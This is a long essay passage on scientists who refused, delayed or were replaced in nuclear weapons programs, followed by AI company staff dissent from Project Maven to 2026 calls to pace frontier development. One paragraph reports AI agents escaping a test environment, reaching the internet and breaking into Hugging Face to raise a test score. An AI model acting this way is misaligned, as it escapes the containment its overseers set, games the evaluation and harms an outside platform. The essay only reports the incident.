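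The most important result concerned graphite, a form of carbon that might replace heavy water, which hardly anyone produced, for slowing neutrons in a natural-uranium reactor. In spring 1940 Fermi and Anderson found that carbon absorbed few enough neutrons to be a practical alternative. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish, but complied when George Pegram, a senior colleague at Columbia, made the same request.

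That June Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, turned these private favours into a system. He wrote to journal editors on his own initiative and arranged for a committee of physicists to review papers on fission before publication. After German troops overran France, Ernest Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

Weart thinks publishing the carbon result might have changed the course of the war. In January 1941 the German physicists Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen measured graphite and concluded that carbon absorbed too many neutrons. The German program then relied on heavy water and never obtained enough. But Park, Herzele and Koeth argue in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024) that Germany's real problem was impure graphite. They recalculated the wartime measurements with modern data. The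 figures below are in millibarns, a unit for how readily a material absorbs neutrons, so lower is better.

| Material and measurement | Wartime figure | Corrected figure |
|---|---|---|
| Pure carbon, Fermi and Anderson, 1940 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| Pure carbon, Bothe and Jensen, 1941 | 7.5 | 3.2 |
| Best graphite made in quantity in Germany, 1941 | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| Commercial American graphite, 1942 | 6.7 | 5.5 |
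| Graphite made for the first American reactor, 1942 | 5.0 | 4.1 |

A German physicist had calculated that a reactor could not work if the figure exceeded 7.8. Even after correction, the figure for the German graphite was barely below that limit, because the graphite contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any Fermi's group considered. The Americans solved the problem by finding an unusually pure petroleum coke in Pennsylvania and giving graphite the highest priority in war production. Germany had stopped receiving American petroleum coke in January 1940, and it was so short of coal-based coke that its steel industry could not meet the army's needs.

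If Fermi had published his figure, Bothe would have had good reason to blame impurities in his sample rather than carbon itself. Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found the boron within months anyway. In February 1942 a German army review acknowledged the impurities but still rejected graphite, because it judged purer carbon practically impossible to make. A Siemens manager claimed after the war that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. The Americans, however, wanted 250 tons for their reactor.

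Ord, writing before Park and colleagues, thought the secrecy had probably forced Germany to rely on heavy water. But he pointed out that Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in 1940, and that the Germans seemed not to have noticed. The secrecy probably delayed Germany's understanding by some months, at a time when the country lacked the materials to make much use of what it would have learned.

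Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI and wanted to know whether one person had reduced the danger from a new technology years in advance. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), she concluded that Szilard probably slowed the German project "in expectation", but that this may not have made much difference because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. This judgement seems right. Szilard could not have known in 1940 how short of coke Germany would be, so his precaution was sensible even though it probably had little effect.

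The censorship system outlasted its original purpose. In *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, the historian told Grace that the campaign had modest success but created the first security review among physicists. Civilian officials gradually took it over, and by 1943 the army was running it. Szilard had helped start this system, which the army later used against his petition.

### Why almost nobody followed Rotblat

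Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team because he feared that Germany would get the bomb first. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls a dinner in March 1944 at which General Leslie Groves said that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. The story is plausible, since Groves testified ten years later that he had regarded Russia as the enemy almost from the day he took charge. When it became clear late in 1944 that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, Rotblat asked to leave.

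The intelligence chief at Los Alamos responded by accusing Rotblat of being a spy. He produced a thick file describing a plan for Rotblat to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat showed that agents had invented conversations in the file, and the chief conceded that it was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

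*Retrospective*, Holdren's obituary of Rotblat in *Science*, calls him the only scientist who left the Manhattan Project on moral grounds once it was clear that Germany would fail to build a bomb. A few others had never joined. Lise Meitner, who had helped explain fission and had escaped from Nazi Germany, refused an invitation, according to Scientific American's *This Year's Nobel Prizes Are a Warning about AI*.

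Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed. Most often they said they were curious to see whether the calculations were right, and wanted to leave debate about using the bomb until after the test. Some believed it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Others agreed with him but feared for their careers. He thought the people who gave these reasons were a minority, and that most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. That may be too harsh, because most of the Chicago scientists polled in July 1945 wanted some kind of demonstration before full use of the bomb. Many scientists therefore cared about the question and kept working anyway.

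Rotblat's departure almost certainly did not delay the project. Ord cites an estimate that between 6,000 and 10,000 scientists worked on it, and the first test was only seven months away. Rotblat was also not allowed to explain why he left, which made it unlikely that anyone would follow his example.

If a larger group had left with Rotblat, it might have delayed the project. Research accounted for only about 8% of the project's cost, but Ord argues that no country could have found many more elite scientists during the war at any price. He doubts that the Nagasaki bomb, which used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium, would have been ready before the war ended without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The Hiroshima bomb used uranium and a much simpler design, so it would probably still have been ready.

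### Shahristani's refusal and Jafar's return

In 1979 Hussain al-Shahristani, a nuclear chemist trained in Toronto, was chief scientific adviser to Iraq's atomic agency. When Saddam Hussein told the agency's scientists to start work on nuclear weapons, Shahristani objected that Iraq had signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Fisk (1997), who interviewed Shahristani in Tehran, writes in *Iraq's chamber of horrors* that Saddam replied that Shahristani was a scientist and he himself was a politician. On 4 December security officers called Shahristani out of a board meeting, arrested him and tortured him for 22 days. He had thought he was too important to the nuclear program for that to happen.

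The Mail & Guardian's *From prisoner to prime minister* (2004) presents Shahristani's arrest as punishment for his refusal, but that may be only part of the explanation. He had also complained to colleagues about the arrest and execution of Shia Muslims, and his interrogators accused him of taking part in religious activities, by which they meant opposing the government.

Shahristani's second refusal was clearly about the bomb. Saddam's half-brother Barzan moved him to a palace, where he had good food and films for some months, and asked him to return to nuclear research. Barzan said Iraq needed an atomic bomb to reshape the Middle East. Shahristani refused and went back to prison, where he was mostly in solitary confinement until he escaped during the air raids of 1991.

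Jafar Dhia Jafar, another of Iraq's leading nuclear scientists, supported him, and the government detained Jafar too, for 18 months according to his colleague Imad Khadouri in MEMRI's *Iraqi Nuclear Scientist Imad Khadouri Reviews Saddam's Nuclear Program*. In June 1981 Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor. In the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility Began Weapons Program*, the physicist Richard Wilson, who visited the ruins the next year, says that Saddam personally released Jafar in July and asked him to lead a secret bomb program. Jafar took the job. Either fear after his detention or patriotism after the Israeli attack could explain his decision.

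It is hard to say how long Shahristani delayed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb. Braut-Hegghammer finds in *Revisiting Osirak* that Israel's 1981 attack triggered a covert weapons program that had not existed before, so in 1979 there was little for Shahristani to delay. Khadouri likewise describes the earlier work as "testing the waters". Still, the loss of two senior scientists may have discouraged Iraq from making a serious start before 1981.

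After the attack Saddam wanted a bomb more urgently, and he needed only one of the two men to agree. Ten years later, in 1991, Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, although its program was badly run. If Jafar had also held out, Saddam would have had to put someone less experienced in charge, and Iraq might well have been further from a bomb by then. But neither man could count on the other to keep refusing, and Saddam could pressure each of them separately.

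### How governments replaced reluctant leaders

Joliot-Curie refused to withhold results in 1939, but he later pledged not to contribute his work to a war against the Soviet Union. In April 1950, while still scientific head of France's atomic agency, he told a Communist party congress that Communist scientists would never give "a jot of their science" to such a war, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The End of the Curie Hold on French Science* (2000).

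Prime Minister Georges Bidault dismissed Joliot-Curie on 28 April. According to Time, Bidault said that Joliot-Curie's public statements and his acceptance of the Communist Party's resolutions made it impossible to keep him. Sweet (2025) adds that a lobby for French nuclear weapons was forming, and that ministers may have feared losing American aid. Joliot-Curie had always opposed a French bomb, but by tying his refusal to the Soviet Union he made it easy for the government to treat it as a question of loyalty.

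Thirteen of Joliot-Curie's colleagues at the agency protested and declared their "entire confidence" in him. The next year one of them, the physicist Francis Perrin, took his job, as Time reported. Perrin still held it when France tested its first bomb in 1960. The protest had almost no consequences for Bidault, but if the thirteen had refused to work for any successor, he would have had to choose between Joliot-Curie and a large part of the country's nuclear expertise.

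The United States government responded to reluctance over the hydrogen bomb by creating a second laboratory. Teller thought Los Alamos was moving too slowly and left in 1951. He and Lawrence pressed for a competing laboratory, with support from the air force. Oppenheimer's advisory committee argued that dividing the talent would slow the work. The Livermore laboratory opened in September 1952.

Two months later Los Alamos exploded the first full-scale hydrogen device. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed. So Los Alamos had not delayed the hydrogen bomb much, and the country did not need Livermore to get it. But having a second laboratory weakened any future refusal, because if the staff of one objected to a design, the government could now give the work to the other.

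Oppenheimer had left the advisory committee by 1953 and was only a consultant when the Atomic Energy Commission suspended his security clearance that December. The commission cited his old Communist associations and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. Kenneth Nichols, who had handled Szilard's petition in 1945, signed the charges as the commission's general manager. After a four-week hearing in the spring of 1954, a review board found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two votes to one, against restoring his clearance. The commission, led by Lewis Strauss, agreed by four votes to one, with Henry Smyth dissenting, a day before Oppenheimer's contract was due to expire.

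The hydrogen bomb already existed, so the decision could not have sped up its development. Its main effect was to show other advisers that the government might later treat unwelcome advice as evidence against them. Hundreds of scientists at Los Alamos signed a protest, but the laboratory's work continued.

Ishrat Hussain Usmani had run Pakistan's atomic agency since 1960 and sent hundreds of young scientists abroad for training. In January 1972, weeks after Pakistan lost a war to India, President Zulfikar Ali Bhutto gathered the country's scientists at Multan and asked them to build a bomb. Usmani doubted that Pakistan had the industry to do it. Bhutto replaced him with Munir Ahmad Khan, a reactor engineer at the IAEA who had been warning Pakistan's leaders about India's nuclear program since 1965.

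Usmani had unintentionally made himself easy to replace by training the staff that Khan inherited. Pakistan still took more than a decade to develop a weapon, mainly because it struggled to produce fissile material. Usmani's doubts about the country's industry were reasonable, but Bhutto wanted someone who would start anyway.

### When a refusal costs a program time

Nazi persecution drove far more scientists out of Germany than any of these refusals took from a weapons program. Ord reports that half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the scientific literature before 1933 emigrated. Ten physicists and four chemists who had won or would later win Nobel prizes left soon after Hitler came to power. Ord thinks the resulting shortage of exceptional scientists was the main thing that might have made a German bomb impractical, even though Germany had enough industry to build one. The emigrants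 left years before anyone knew about fission, but their departure had the effect a refusal would need to have, because many people with a rare skill left together and the government had nobody as good to replace them.

How hard a scientist is to replace depends more on their work than on their rank or fame. Joliot-Curie and Usmani led national agencies, but their governments could replace them because the staff stayed. Kistiakowsky held a lower position at Los Alamos but would have been harder to replace in 1944. Specialists whose work is needed for the next step can therefore delay a program more than its director can. They have the most power early, before they have trained successors.

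Withholding results requires fuller cooperation than withholding labour. A secret is lost as soon as one laboratory publishes it, so Szilard's publication ban needed the cooperation of every laboratory that could make the measurement. A refusal to work can succeed without being unanimous if the people who remain cannot do the job, but it needs more than a few famous scientists, such as the eighteen physicists at Göttingen.

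Fear of a rival made physicists more willing to withhold results from an enemy but less willing to refuse to work for their own government. American editors accepted censorship in 1940 because of this fear. It also brought many scientists into the Manhattan Project, and Rotblat felt free to leave only when he stopped fearing a German bomb. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical work at Los Alamos during the war, at first declined to work on the hydrogen bomb. He joined after the Korean War began in 1950, partly because he hoped to prove that nobody could build one. Scientists are least likely to refuse when a rival is close behind, which is also when a delay hurts their government most.

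## How bad management of scientists stalls weapons programs

Saddam Hussein's leading nuclear scientist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, was back at work in 1981. Iraq's scientists were mostly willing to build a bomb, but over the next ten years the country spent about a billion dollars on the effort and produced no weapons-grade uranium. Jacques Hymans blames the way Saddam's government managed the scientists. He thinks similar mismanagement is a large part of why most countries that have tried to build a bomb since 1970 have failed or taken decades.

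### Seventeen attempts at a bomb

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans counts 17 countries whose leaders committed to getting a nuclear explosive. He measures each program from that decision until the country first tests a weapon successfully, deploys untested weapons, or its leaders give up.

| Outcome | Projects, with years taken |
|---|---|
| Succeeded, begun before 1970 | United States 3, Soviet Union 4, Britain 6, France 6, China 9, India 10, Israel 15 |
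| Succeeded, begun in 1970 or later | South Africa 5, Pakistan 18, North Korea 29 |
| Abandoned, all begun in 1970 or later | Syria 6, South Korea 8, Iraq 9, Brazil 12, Yugoslavia 13, Libya 33 |
| Undecided when Hymans wrote | Iran 26 |

All seven early projects succeeded. Hymans says they took about seven years on average, though his figures average closer to seven and a half. Only three of the ten later projects succeeded, and those took about 17 years on average. If the starting date had made no difference, all seven early projects would have been among the ten successes only about once in a hundred times.

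The averages are less reliable than the success rates. Seventeen years is the mean of three very different numbers, and South Africa was as quick as the early powers. The start dates are also debatable. Hymans counts India's program from 1964, when Shastri agreed to a study. Counting from 1972, when Indira Gandhi probably approved a device, would give two years. He counts France's from December 1954, when the CEA was already building reactors at Marcoule to make plutonium.

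Hymans took most of his cases from an existing dataset. He removed Argentina, because he thinks it never had a weapons project, and added Yugoslavia, because President Josip Broz Tito ordered one in 1974. He dates North Korea's success to 2009, since its 2006 test largely failed. He leaves out Nazi Germany and Sweden because their leaders never fully committed to a bomb. Leaving them out helps keep the early record free of failures. He says other scholars' lists show the same trend.

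### Why rulers get in their own way

The trend is surprising because the technology should have become easier. The physics was no longer secret, and nearly all the later countries had run a research reactor before they started. Hymans finds several other explanations incomplete. The NPT, for example, brought inspections and export controls, but these were weak until the 1990s, about twenty years after the slowdown began. In *Spinning in place* (2012), his chapter on Iraq, he recalls that the IAEA's head of safeguards praised the country's "exemplary" compliance shortly before inspectors discovered its secret program.

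Money doesn't explain the trend either. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans calculates that the countries that failed were, on average, richer at the start than those that succeeded. Weak commitment from political leaders also doesn't explain it, since several French prime ministers tried to ignore the 1954 decision and France still had a bomb within six years.

He looks instead at state institutions, and borrows two types of state from the sociologist Max Weber. In a "legal-rational" state, rules and habits make it hard for a leader to overrule officials on technical questions. In a "neopatrimonial" state, power depends on the ruler's personal favour, and officials expect him to interfere. Real countries fall between the two. Most of the early projects were in countries near the legal-rational end, while most of the later ones were in developing countries with weaker institutions.

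Building a bomb requires people to make many technical judgements, cooperate and admit when something has failed. Hymans thinks they do this well if they have ample resources, control over their own work and an emotional commitment to the project, usually from national pride. A neopatrimonial ruler who badly wants the bomb tends to set a deadline, promote loyal people and threaten the rest. The scientists then learn to promise what he wants to hear, hide errors and blame each other. When the results don't come, he pushes harder. Hymans (2012) concludes in *Botching the Bomb* that the harder politicians have pushed, the less productive their programs have become.

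### Iraq's 45-day centrifuge

Iraqi scientists had a strong motive after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, and Hymans thinks the project went well for a while. Jafar's team concentrated on electromagnetic enrichment, which uses magnets to separate beams of heavier and lighter uranium atoms. In May 1987 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs, 2013), a review of Hymans's book, recounts how Kamel abruptly turned the program towards centrifuges, which devalued much of the earlier work. He also made scientists compete by repeating work that others had already finished.

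Kamel asked Mahdi Obeidi, who led the centrifuge team, how long the first machine would take. Obeidi thought two years but said one, because he was afraid of displeasing Kamel. Kamel gave him 45 days. The team rushed, and the expensive rotor cracked on its first test run. In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq began a crash program to make a single bomb from reactor fuel it had bought abroad, but that program also stalled.

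Saddam knew little about this. According to OODA Loop (2003), the physicist Imad Khadduri later wrote that the head of the program used "blatant exaggeration" when telling Saddam how much bomb material it was making. The Iraqis misled Saddam to protect themselves, unlike Bhabha, who had misled his government about the difficulty of a bomb so that it would approve a program.

In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer draws on Iraqi archives and interviews and finds instead that the scientists mostly ran the program without interference. In 1985 they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without saying what it would be. By 1987 they knew they would miss the date, and after a reorganization they blamed an agency that Kamel led. Saddam responded by putting Kamel in charge of the program. Kamel ignored Saddam's rule against seeking foreign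 help and bought equipment from Germany and elsewhere, and the work began to advance. Braut-Hegghammer thinks Iraq would probably have had a bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait.

Hymans thinks the program had collapsed from within by 1991. Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the years before 1987 better, because Kamel's bullying can't explain the six years of slow progress before he arrived. But a rotor cracked after a 45-day rush, which is good evidence that his methods also did harm. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer both blame Iraq's weak institutions, but they disagree about whether Saddam's government failed mainly by interfering too much or by knowing too little.

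### How Nie Rongzhen shielded China's scientists

China exploded a 22-kiloton device in October 1964, even though Mao Zedong was as intrusive as any ruler in the table and the country went through a famine during the project. This looks like evidence against Hymans's argument. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who liked to say, "As a manager, I am a servant," ran the program, and Hymans gives him much of the credit.

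Nie had to protect his scientists from the Communist Party, which distrusted people who had trained in the West, as many of the leading physicists had. In the purge of 1957, officials labelled 30% of Peking University's physics graduates "rightists" and sent them to the countryside, according to *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?*. The Soviet Union, which had promised China a prototype bomb, refused to deliver it in 1959 and withdrew its advisers the next year.

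Nie heard complaints from missile scientists that local party committees treated them like technicians and ordered them to do farm work. He investigated, found the same problem across the Academy of Sciences, and drafted fourteen rules that the party issued in July 1961. Their main provisions required party officials to trust scientists politically, protect them from interference and leave them five full days of a six-day week for their own work (Wang 2010, *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976*). Most scientists also received promotions and higher pay in this period.

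The same month, the Chinese Communist Party Central Committee (1961) ordered other parts of the government to supply the nuclear industry with people, factories, equipment and medicine. Senior politicians, including Zhou Enlai and Liu Shaoqi, helped keep Mao's campaigns away from the program. Mao had given it about ten years, and nobody seems to have imposed deadlines like Kamel's.

Hymans argues that China built its bomb just in time. The test came three years ahead of the original target, and in 1966 Mao launched the Cultural Revolution, during which many scientists ended up doing farm labour. The navy's nuclear submarine project, which had less protection, suffered badly. Hymans thinks that if Nie had been merely competent, China would probably not have had a bomb by the end of the 1960s.

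The Cultural Revolution plausibly slowed China's weapons program, but this is not certain, because China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, a year into the turmoil. Zhou Enlai and Nie Rongzhen had put the weapons institutes under military control to protect them. Attackers still beat to death Yao Tongbin, a metallurgist who directed work on space materials, in June 1968. Zhou then ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers. Nie had to write self-criticisms after Mao's supporters accused him of "blind trust" in experts.

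Wang's history complicates Hymans's claim that an eager ruler harms a weapons program. Wang finds that scientists' conditions improved mainly because the leadership needed weapons, especially after the Soviet advisers left, so Mao's desire for a bomb helped Nie get his rules approved. Hymans accepts that Mao's interest both helped and hurt the program. China seems to have differed in having someone between Mao and the laboratory.

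### What Fuhrmann and Kampani doubt

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Gaurav Kampani admired Hymans's book but criticized its argument in *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), to which Hymans replied. Fuhrmann thinks Hymans dismissed other explanations too quickly. For instance, the speed of the Manhattan Project is hard to explain without World War II. Hymans also claims that management explains at least as much as export controls and safeguards do, but he never compares their effects in his case studies.

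Fuhrmann is right that several causes are mixed together in these failures. South Korea gave up under American pressure. Israel destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. In Iraq, defeat in the Gulf War let inspectors dismantle what remained of the program, although Hymans points out that American bombs in 1991 mostly missed the nuclear sites. Libya is much stronger evidence for Hymans's argument. It bought a full set of centrifuge equipment from the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, and inspectors later found much of it still in its packing crates.

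Kampani doubts that meddling caused the failures. He notes that Saddam left his scientists alone from 1981 to 1987, and he blames Jafar for much of what went wrong. Jafar kept research groups from talking to each other and insisted on his own approach to electromagnetic enrichment over one that had already worked elsewhere. Iraq also had too few specialists and a weak industrial base. Kampani asks why the same government managed to build missiles and chemical weapons, and Hymans's reply doesn't really answer this.

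Kampani also thinks secrecy makes a bomb program hard to manage under any ruler. Politicians can't judge the physics, so they depend on other experts to check the work, and a secret program keeps most of those experts out. Secrecy alone doesn't decide the outcome, though. The Manhattan Project was also secret, but unlike Iraq's program, it had enough first-rate physicists to catch each other's mistakes.

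Hymans replied that "institutions are not destiny". Weak institutions make bad management likely, but an exceptional person can offset their effects, as Nie did, or make matters worse, as Kamel did. Kampani had written that the evidence shows neopatrimonial rule is necessary but not sufficient for failure, and Hymans accepted this as a fair summary of what he wanted to prove.

Weak government does not always stall a weapons program. Hymans used an index of government capacity as a rough test, and Fuhrmann lists the ten countries that scored low on it. Four of them built a bomb, five failed and Iran was undecided. Of the seven countries without low scores, six succeeded and South Korea failed. Hymans reports a correlation of -0.57 between the index and project efficiency, correcting the figure of 0.77 in his book, and calls the measure very crude. The United States, which built a bomb faster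 than any other country, scored below Britain, France, Israel and South Africa.

The theory is therefore more useful for identifying which programs are likely to struggle than for explaining why a particular one did. If a good manager can rescue a program in a badly governed country, predicting how fast that program will progress requires knowing who runs the laboratory.

### Delay without dissent

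Obeidi and Shahristani both delayed Iraq's bomb, and a foreign intelligence agency counting centrifuges might not have been able to tell the two kinds of delay apart. Obeidi was trying to build the bomb, and Saddam could have removed his difficulty by giving him the two years he thought he needed. Shahristani, who was trying to stop it, went to prison rather than work on it and would have refused however well Saddam ran the program.

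Threats can end a scientist's refusal to work, and Jafar may have returned partly out of fear. But they make mismanagement worse, because frightened people hide more. Braut-Hegghammer writes that Kamel threatened to imprison anyone who deliberately caused delays but never carried out the threat. This is weak evidence that there was little sabotage, since Kamel was willing to punish people.

Bad management and deliberate resistance by scientists both slowed Yugoslavia's weapons program. From the early 1950s the country sent many young scientists to laboratories in Western Europe and North America, and thousands of its scientists, engineers and other technical staff eventually moved to the West. When Tito ordered a bomb in 1974, too few qualified people remained to build one. Hymans says that those who left had learned abroad that most leading scientists found nuclear weapons loathsome, and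 that they could have better careers there. Kampani replies that it's hard to tell whether principle or ambition led them to leave. The physicist Ivan Supek is a clearer case of deliberate resistance, because he stayed and campaigned against nuclear weapons.

If Hymans is even partly right, treating scientists well can speed up a weapons program. Nie's fourteen rules gave scientists much of what they would ask of any employer, and this helped Mao get a bomb. The rules let scientists decide how to do work whose purpose the party had already set. India's scientists also had more influence over the goal, and Ramanna's group used it to push for an explosion. Argentina's CNEA had similar independence and used it to pursue reactors and enrichment. Autonomy makes scientists more effective, so its effect on a weapons program depends on whether they want the weapon.

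Hymans concluded in 2012 that outsiders should let Iran's rulers hinder the country's program themselves, and avoid attacks that might unite its scientists behind the regime. That may have been sound advice for a foreign government, but it relies on scientists continuing to work under people like Kamel. Wang reports that political repression during China's Cultural Revolution killed 106 scientists from the Academy of Sciences, and that scientists working on nuclear weapons escaped the worst of it.

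## What AI researchers have changed by dissenting inside their companies

In April 2018 more than 3,000 Google employees signed a letter asking their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to withdraw the company from Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to pick out people and objects in drone footage. The signers wrote that Google should not be in the business of war. About a dozen employees resigned. In June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it ran out the next year, and Pichai published a set of principles that ruled out designing AI for weapons.

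Protests like this one are internal dissent, meaning open disagreement by staff with their employer's course, from memos and petitions to resignation. Dissent can change what a company says, what its policies are, or what AI it develops. Google's staff changed a policy, but the Pentagon gave the work to other companies, much as earlier governments had replaced reluctant scientists. Palantir, which sells data software to governments, became a leading contractor on Maven.

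Google removed the pledge on weapons from its principles in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's Google DeepMind AI laboratory, and another senior executive explained the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

### The staff who brought Sam Altman back

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Hundreds of employees took his side that weekend (Abrams and Williams, *OpenAI uprising offers a critical lesson on maintaining employee confidence in leadership*, 2023). Eventually more than 700 of about 770 signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, also signed, although as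 a director he had voted to fire Altman. Altman was back within five days, but experts quoted in *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco* (Hetzner, 2023) warned that OpenAI might still lose staff.

No other group of AI employees has won so much so quickly, and this group won it for Altman, a chief executive whose board had tried to remove him. Some directors worried about safety, but the board's complaint was about candour, so the dispute was not simply between speed and caution. Many employees were loyal to Altman or feared that the company would collapse, and some stood to get rich from a planned share sale.

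The threat worked because almost everyone with the necessary skills joined it, and the directors had nobody to replace them with. The signers also risked little because of Microsoft's offer. The thirteen French scientists who protested when their government dismissed Frédéric Joliot-Curie in 1950 made no such threat, and one of them took his job.

### What the July 2026 statement asked for

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, had escaped from a test environment and reached the internet. The agents then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. A week later, employees of frontier AI companies, which develop the most capable models, published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

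The signers warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their one request was that the US government support international work on the technology and rules needed to pace automated AI research. Pacing means deliberately controlling the speed of frontier development across companies and countries.

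The signers wanted the ability to arrange a pause later, with a neutral party checking that every company complied. They did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

An early version of the statement listed 1,171 signatories. The count passed 1,200 within a day or so and 1,300 by September. The signers included Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and several of the company's other founders also signed.

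Altman told reporters in Washington that pacing was in everyone's interest and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause development. The leaders of both companies therefore supported the statement, though employees who added comments did so in a personal capacity.

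A statement is not dissent in the ordinary sense if the employer helped write it and it requires nothing of the employer. Leo Szilard weakened his 1945 petition to attract more of his colleagues, but he still asked for something the people running the project did not want to do. The AI statement attracted chief scientists and a chief executive partly because signing it did not require them to change anything. A sceptic could call it lobbying, since rules that applied to every company would keep the leading ones from being overtaken while they slowed down.

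This description would be too harsh for many of the signers, some of whom asked for more than the statement did. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he would like companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government became involved. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

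Schulman also thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. This is probably its main value to dissenters. An employee worried about the speed of development can now point out that the company's most senior scientists have put the same worry in writing, so managers can't easily dismiss it as eccentric.

But managers can also cite the statement in reply, because its signers accepted that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, a game theory problem in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each participant has a reason not to. If Anthropic stopped training new models for six months, for example, its customers could move to OpenAI, which would still be building more dangerous systems. An employee who wants one company to stop by itself has to answer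 that argument and won't find an answer in the statement.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human abilities.

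Coxon criticized OpenAI and Anthropic for different reasons, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake. At Anthropic, he said, people understood the risks but were determined to get there first because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Many scientists joined the Manhattan Project for a similar reason, to get the bomb before Germany did.

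An Anthropic researcher who resigned reached more than 100 million people overnight with his posts, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). When Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos in 1944, he was not allowed to tell even his colleagues why.

Coxon also had support from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was right, estimated the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of the company's safety teams, wrote in a personal capacity that the most senior employees were the most concerned.

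Such fears were not new. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the typical respondent put a 5% chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of advanced systems. But researchers had usually made their most damaging criticisms as they left their companies, while Hubinger and Marks still worked for the company they were criticizing.

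Four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay calling on companies to slow the rate at which they improved their models, though he added that progress would still seem fast. In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) quotes him as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", but points out that Amodei still planned to keep building. Altman joined the call for a slowdown, as did Elon Musk, who owns a competing AI developer.

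President Trump rejected the proposed AI slowdown almost immediately, telling reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). He then called the risks a hoax and efforts to limit AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" (ABC News, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*). According to Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he saw AI mainly as a contest with China and wanted as little regulation as possible. Congress was divided. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce a bill to pause AI development, but Garekar thought significant legislation was unlikely before a major incident.

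Amodei would probably have called for a slowdown at some point even if Coxon had left quietly. He had signed the July statement, and his essay says he changed his mind over several months, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since the summer. He may have started writing the essay before Coxon resigned. But Amodei needed to respond because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and its head of alignment had just told a very large audience that the company had no plan for superintelligence. The resignation probably affected when he published the essay, and perhaps how blunt it was.

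### Testing the claims about company policy

In *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*, a report for the news site Axios, Curi (2026) argues that some researchers have become nearly as influential as Altman or Amodei in the debate over AI regulation. She attributes this to a shortage of top researchers, for whom competition in 2025 pushed some pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told her that AI chief executives had to prioritize safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

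Curi's examples are a political donation, OpenAI's position on two state bills, and Anthropic's negotiations with the Pentagon. The evidence is much stronger for the donation than for the other two.

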